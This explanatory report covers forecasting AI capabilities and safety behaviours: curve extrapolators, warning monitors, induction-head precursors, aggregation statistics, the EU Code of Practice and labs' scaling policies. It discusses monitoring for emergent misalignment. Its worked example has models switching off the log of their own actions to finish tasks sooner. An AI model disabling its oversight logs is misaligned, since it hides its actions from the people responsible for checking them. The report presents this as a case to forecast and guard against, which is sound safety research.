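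Across ten base models, these measures had a rank correlation of between 0.90 and 0.99 with the finished models' scores on real software repairs. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.) The measures help a developer choose which model to train further. They don't predict when the first model will gain an ability, because they require an agent that can already do the task.

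### Learning to extrapolate from past curves

No single formula fits accuracy curves that rise, stall and fall. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, therefore trained a neural network, NeuNeu, on past curves to predict how new ones will continue. NeuNeu takes a model's accuracy at earlier checkpoints, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of validation text. It outputs a range of likely accuracies at a later point. The training data came from 144 public pretraining runs, each with results on 66 tasks.

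Given the first 20 percent of a new run, NeuNeu predicted the rest with a mean error of 1.99 percentage points. An S-shaped curve fitted to each task had an error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curve the model's true later loss. NeuNeu also identified the better of two training configurations 77 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the S-shaped curve. NeuNeu's 80 percent prediction intervals contained 77.6 percent of the results, and it worked on tasks and model families not in its training set.

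About 90 percent of the improvement came from learning the shapes of accuracy curves, and the rest came from the token probabilities. When the researchers replaced those probabilities with their average, the benefit disappeared, which is direct evidence that averaging discards useful information.

A low mean error doesn't show that a method can predict jumps. If it missed a 60-point jump on one of the 66 tasks and was perfect on the others, its mean error would be only 0.9 points. The tasks are also limited to those that a program can score as right or wrong from a fixed set of answers. The forecasts extend a run that has already started and don't cover the step from one model size to the next.

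Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested many forecasters on 682 public training runs. Their skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than repeating the last value seen. A version of NeuNeu without token probabilities scored 0.35 on pretraining runs and 0.15 on fine-tuning runs, while a general-purpose curve fitter scored 0.66 and 0.55. NeuNeu was at a disadvantage because Hu's team designed it to predict accuracy, and these were loss curves. But another learned extrapolator, NCPL, fell from 0.79 to 0.28 when its training data no longer included close relatives of the test runs. Learned extrapolators may do well mainly when trained on similar runs.

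Language models can also forecast training runs, and they can use information that isn't in the curve. Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of small models that differed in one planned code change, which took effect only after the part of the run that forecasters could see. Picking whichever model was ahead at the end of that part was right 46 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, given a description of the change, were right on all 36 pairs. Runs that would later fail were much harder to spot. The best general monitor caught 41 percent of them when allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs.

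### Lead time and false alarms

A warning system monitors a training run and raises an alarm when it predicts that a behavior will appear. Its value depends on its lead time and its false-alarm rate, the share of runs without the behavior that still set off the alarm. Researchers need runs without the behavior to measure that rate.

The false alarm rate matters most when the behavior is rare. Suppose the behavior appears in one run out of 20, and a monitor catches every case but raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other runs. In 400 runs, the monitor would raise 20 correct alarms and 19 false ones.

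An alarm that always goes off at the moment a behavior appears correlates perfectly with the time of the event but gives no advance warning. A monitor can also sort safe models from dangerous ones accurately without giving advance warning. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, studied models that become broadly harmful after narrow training, for example on bad medical advice. Every ten steps, the researchers measured how far a model's internal activity had moved along seven directions linked to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. The monitor missed 1.8 percent of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of safe ones.

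Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, however, 4 triggered the alarm before the behavior crossed the danger threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint, and 4 afterward. The median lead time was zero, so the monitor would not give a developer time to prepare. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a cheap way to decide which checkpoints need full testing.

### A precursor inside the network

A network may build part of the machinery for a skill before the skill appears. The best-understood case is *induction*, copying a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs. Dalloway" has appeared once, a model with this skill predicts "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs." appears. One attention head, the previous-token head, records which token came before each position. A second, the induction head, uses those records to find what followed "Mrs." last time. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in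 Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that the previous-token head develops first. In a study of 34 models, every model with more than one layer changed abruptly as its induction heads formed, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) predicts the timing of this jump from the training settings. Larger batches and longer contexts make it happen earlier, while model size makes no difference. But such a formula predicts the same timing for every run with the same settings, so it can't account for random differences between runs. Baherwani and colleagues found that some of the smallest Pythia models never learned a repetition task, depending on the random seed, while all ten runs at 160 million parameters learned it.

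In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe tried to predict when induction would appear in individual training runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm went off when the score of the previous-token head passed a fixed threshold, and its timing had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the timing of induction. An alarm based on the training loss, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, had the same correlation. But the median lead time was 975 steps for the previous-token head and 50 for the loss, so only the head gave useful warning.

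To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 models that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on text without repetition, and five had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then publicly committed to the rule, predicting that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and trained new models to test it. The prediction was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

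Howe next tried to break the rule with a language in which knowing the previous token helps with ordinary prediction, so training favors the previous-token head whether or not the model can learn induction. The rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where induction was impossible. The precursor had been reliable only because the head had no other use in the original language.

To fix this, Howe waited until the model also showed early signs of copying before raising the alarm. This combined test, which Howe had specified before the experiment, raised no false alarms in the same 10 runs. In runs where induction did appear, the alarms came in the same order as induction did, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

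The delay between the alarm and the event also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Over 80 runs, the alarm typically came at 84 percent of the steps needed to reach the event. Howe used this ratio to form a new rule that induction appears at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and the rule held in all five runs of another blind test.

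This rule applies to more settings but is less precise. An alarm at step 5,400 would put the jump between about steps 6,000 and 7,300, a range not much narrower than the spread of the original 30 runs. The rule helps most when the settings are new and nobody knows when the jump typically happens.

### From two-layer models to frontier models

The order of events does seem to hold in larger models. Howe found that the previous-token head preceded induction in public checkpoints from all three model families examined (Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2), with models of up to about a billion parameters. But the Pythia models in this comparison all jumped at the same checkpoint, and Howe had only one run per configuration, so we can't tell from these results whether the alarm predicts differences between runs.

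The forecasts depended on researchers already knowing how induction works. For most dangerous abilities, no one has identified a precursor, and researchers usually find one by studying models that already have the ability. The forecaster also has to name the ability in advance.

The false-alarm rate is also harder to measure for large models. Howe did the whole project on one consumer graphics card, including dozens of runs in which the skill was impossible. A frontier developer usually trains only one model at its largest size. It could train blocked versions of smaller models, for example by removing the data an ability needs, but would then have to assume that the largest model has the same false-alarm rate. The rate is uncertain even for Howe's small models. With the correct alarm for each language, Howe saw no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up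 to about 9 percent.

These warnings can become unreliable when the training method or the model changes. Howe also studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples long before it learns the general rule. One alarm gave 10,400 steps of warning under the usual training method, but that lead collapsed when Howe changed the method. Similarly, when Nghiem and colleagues applied the main version of their misalignment monitor to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without recalibrating it, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. After they refitted it with labeled examples from that model, it missed 16 percent.

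## Guidance for safety forecasts

For some forecasts, an aggregate is the right thing to predict. If a developer wants to know how many people it will need next year to review suspicious conversations, the total number of conversations matters more than the number on each topic. Splitting the data by topic adds noise and can make the forecast worse.

### When an average forecasts better

An average uses more data than any of its parts. Suppose a test has 2,000 questions in 20 equal groups, and a model gets about half of them right. The standard error is 1.1 percentage points for the overall score and 5 points for each group's score. A gain of 5 points from one model to the next would stand out in the overall score but not in the score for any one group.

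Aggregation can also make a forecast more accurate. In "Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?" (1960), the economists Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches argued that one equation for a total can predict it better than the sum of separate equations for each company. Researchers never know the exact equation for a company's behavior, so each equation they use is somewhat wrong, and some of these errors cancel in the total. Zellner (2009), in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*, quotes Robert Solow, who called the opposing view "one of the deep-seated prejudices of the economics profession". Pakes (1979), in *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems*, notes that errors in the measured variables can produce the same effect.

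Errors cancel only to the extent that they differ. If the forecast for each of n groups has an error variance of s², and the errors of any two groups have a correlation of r, the error variance of the average is

s² [r + (1 − r)/n]

With 20 groups and a typical error of 5 points per group, the average is off by about 1.1 points if the errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), but by 3.6 points if their correlation is 0.5. A new training method could improve every group at once, and the resulting forecast errors would cancel very little in the average.

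Forecasters can predict the total and divide it among the groups (a *top-down* forecast), or predict each group and add up the results (a *bottom-up* forecast). A bottom-up forecast keeps all the information about the groups but relies on noisier data, as Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos explain in their textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*. Grunfeld and Griliches's argument applies only when the goal is to predict the total. A safety team that cares about one dangerous group can still check its group forecasts against the total, because they should add up to roughly that number.

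### False alarms from splitting

Suppose a safety team tests 20 groups for a decline, using the usual 5 percent significance level. If the tests are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of groups, but this makes real declines harder to detect.

A better option is to use the 5 percent level as a first screen and then retest only the groups that fail it, using new questions. Here is how the three rules compare when each group has 400 questions, accuracy is near 50 percent and one group has really dropped by 10 points:

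| Rule | Chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed | Chance of catching the real drop |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level | 64% | 81% |
| 0.25% level (5% divided by 20) | 5% | 42% |
| 5% level, then a retest at 5% | 5% or less | 65% |

When nothing is wrong, the team has to retest only one group on average, so the extra cost is small.

### Partial pooling

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the overall rate and a group's own noisy rate. *Partial pooling* combines them, giving more weight to the group's rate when there is more data behind it:

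estimate = B × (group's rate) + (1 − B) × (overall rate), with B = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's rate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. Forecasters can estimate τ² by taking the variance of the measured rates and subtracting the variance expected from sampling noise. If the measured rates have a variance of 34 squared points and noise accounts for 18, τ² is 16 and τ is 4 points.

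Suppose a model fails 10 percent of tasks overall but 24 percent (12 of 50) in one group. The standard error for that group is about 6 points, so B, the weight on the group's own rate, is 16/(16 + 36), or 0.31, and the group's estimated failure rate is 14.3 percent. The 95 percent range runs from about 8 to 21 percent. If the group had the same observed failure rate on 500 tasks, B would be 0.81 and the estimate 21.4 percent.

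Partial pooling can hide the group a safety team is looking for. Suppose accuracy rises by 5 points on average with each tenfold increase in compute, but one group's accuracy falls by 3 points, with a standard error of 4. With τ at 2 points, B is 0.2, and the pooled estimate for that group is a gain of 3.4 points. This is reasonable if the group is much like the others and the measured fall is noise, but wrong if the group scales differently. Forecasters should pool only groups they have reason to think are similar, and publish the unpooled figures too.

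### Measuring how evenly a score is spread

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a single number, HARMONY, for how well a benchmark's average represents its parts. Suppose a benchmark has k subdomains, and subdomain i contains a share w_i of the questions. If a model's accuracy is a_i in that subdomain and m overall, then

K_i = exp(−((a_i − m)/b)²)

p_i = w_i K_i / Σ w_j K_j

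HARMONY = −(1/ln k) Σ p_i ln p_i

The first line gives a subdomain less weight the further its accuracy is from the average, and b sets how quickly the weight falls. The last line is the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. It equals 1 when all the subdomains have equal weight and is close to 0 when one has nearly all of it.

The researchers calculated HARMONY for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They then removed very similar questions to make each benchmark more balanced. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. Part of this difference may be because the researchers removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY.

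Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting HARMONY beside accuracy. That would help readers judge claims about broad competence, but it isn't enough for safety. Suppose a benchmark has 20 equal subdomains, and a model scores 80 percent on 19 of them and 30 percent on the other. The paper's formula gives a nearly perfect HARMONY of 0.98, because the weak subdomain gets almost no weight and the other 19 share the rest equally. A safety report should therefore also give the worst subdomain's score.

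The researchers also group questions by how similarly a model responds to them, so the subdomains can differ from model to model. Forecasters studying a scaling trend need the same groups at every model size. HARMONY also works with fixed groups, and the researchers got similar results with them.

### A procedure for forecasting a behavior

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model will switch off the log of its own actions to finish a task sooner. It has tested three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. Each model did 2,000 tasks with a deadline and 2,000 without one, and this is how often it switched off the log:

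| Model | No deadline | Deadline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 0.5% | 2.25% |
| B | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| C | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Someone who saw only the average would think that the problem had shrunk and then leveled off. These nine steps would give the developer a better forecast:

1. Name the event and its unit. Here the event is switching off the log, and the unit is one task. Without a unit, nobody can convert the forecast into expected harm. At 2 percent per task, an agent that does 100 tasks has an 87 percent chance of switching off the log at least once.
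2. Fix the groups before seeing the results. Otherwise, a forecaster can keep splitting the data until some group looks alarming. The groups should come from features of the tasks, such as deadlines or tools, because sorting tasks by earlier models' scores can create opposite trends by itself.
3. Plot the groups beside the average, with error bars. In this example, the graph would show that the average is flat between models B and C because one rate rose as much as the other fell.
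4. Test for a crossover, since opposite trends can appear by chance. Between models A and C, the rate fell by 3 points without a deadline and rose by 1.5 points with one. The Gail–Simon test gives a p-value of about 0.00001, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.
5. Hold the mix of tasks fixed, and forecast changes in the mix separately. If 80 percent of real tasks had deadlines, the three averages would be 1.2, 1.2 and 1.8 percent, so the same models would seem to be getting worse. Where possible, the developer should also keep post-training and the reasoning budget the same, because changing either can reverse a trend.
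6. Fit several curve shapes, because curves that agree on past models can disagree about the next one. If the rate with a deadline keeps doubling, the next model will switch off the log in 4 percent of those tasks. A straight line through models B and C gives 3 percent. The developer should report both.
7. Backtest on larger models left out of the fit, because a close fit to past data doesn't show that an extrapolation is reliable. From models A and B alone, the doubling curve correctly predicts 2 percent for model C on tasks with a deadline. A straight line through the averages predicts 0.75 percent overall, half the true rate. The backtest should cover at least as large an increase in compute as the real forecast, and it should count false alarms as well as misses.
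8. Report the worst credible group. For the next model, this is tasks with a deadline, at 3 to 4 percent before allowing for sampling error. Some customers may give the model only tasks like these, and attackers will look for whatever works best. When there are many small groups, the developer should use partially pooled estimates and report the upper end of each range, so that the worst group isn't just the unluckiest one.
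9. State what would void the forecast. A new training method, new tools or a much longer reasoning budget could each change the trend. Without such a list, people may keep using a forecast after the conditions behind it have changed.

Steps 1, 2 and 9 require no extra computing, so even a small team can do them. The backtest is the hardest to do well, because a developer may have only a few comparable models.

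### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. They can meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter includes several commitments about forecasting:

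- For each major risk, a company defines measurable tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions.
- The company runs lighter tests throughout a model's life. It chooses what triggers them, such as a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or an increase in inference compute.
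- The company adds a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for later gains in capability, for tests that don't bring out everything a model can do, and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
- The company lists the foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would no longer hold, and updates its report if one of them occurs.

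These commitments cover much of steps 1, 7 and 9 above. They also require every company to assess four risks separately: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But companies choose their own triggers and margins, so two companies could both comply while differing greatly in how cautious they are.

One rule prevents an average from hiding a dangerous gain. A company can do less work on a model if it shows that the model is about as safe as an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must not score higher than the earlier one on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially raise the risk. If its score rose by 10 points on one hacking test and fell by 10 on another, its average would stay the same, but the model probably wouldn't qualify.

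The Commission's code also requires companies to compare results across versions of a model and across test settings, which could reveal differences between training phases or reasoning budgets. The code does not require companies to split a single benchmark's results by difficulty or topic, so a company could comply and still miss opposite trends within a benchmark.

The regulator may also have trouble checking the forecasts. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting wrote that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, and they recommended a technical foresight unit. METR (2025) published a free template to help companies write their own frameworks, which includes a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers.

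### How developers space their tests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set separate thresholds for different kinds of risk, but they handle the gaps between tests differently. Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to choose a safe gap. Its first policy, in 2023, called for a buffer based on a sixfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods), but the company dropped this number in 2024. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) explains that it couldn't make confident predictions about such a buffer with its techniques. It considered the risk small while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

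Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) schedules risk assessments mainly by time, whereas the 2024 policy required a full round of tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses when a new model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six, so a lot can change between reports. Each report assesses every threat separately and then the overall risk, an approach that GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* considers an advance on the system cards that companies publish with new models.

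According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI runs cheap "Scalable Evaluations" often and more rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. It also treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including biological and chemical capabilities. It defines two thresholds: High, for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for those that could create new routes.

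In August 2026, OpenAI applied the higher threshold to Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. Separate thresholds worked here in that the company identified the specific danger before release. But it did so by testing an existing model, so this is not evidence that it could have forecast the capability.

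Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, with the EU code.

### Thresholds that depend on one trend

One of Anthropic's most important thresholds relies on an aggregate trend. Its policy treats AI research as dramatically accelerated if aggregate capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause of much of the change. Doubling the rate means two years of ordinary progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

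The July 2026 update addresses a case in which two trends cancel. Suppose progress from ordinary sources slows from 9-fold to 3-fold a year while AI tools contribute another 3-fold. The total is still 9-fold, so the threshold isn't crossed, although AI now accounts for half of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic argues there could be good reason to expect such a trend to continue rather than accelerate. That is reasonable if ordinary progress keeps slowing, but if it holds at 3-fold and the contribution from AI rises to 9-fold, the total will jump to 27-fold a year. A forecaster would need to track the two contributions separately to anticipate this. Anthropic acknowledges the threshold has been difficult to define in practice.

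An outside review shows how much an aggregate can depend on what it includes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the review thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. That is close to the threshold, but the threshold covers capabilities in general, and progress on less clearly specified tasks may be slower. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

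The shared limits that Pachocki proposed would also rely heavily on pretraining loss, although Kaplan notes that they would include other measurements too. oaoage reports Anthropic's warning that a company could change its loss figure through its choice of training setup or evaluation format. Anthropic instead plans to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring evasion separately is a clear improvement for safety forecasts, because an overall capability score could hide gains in it.
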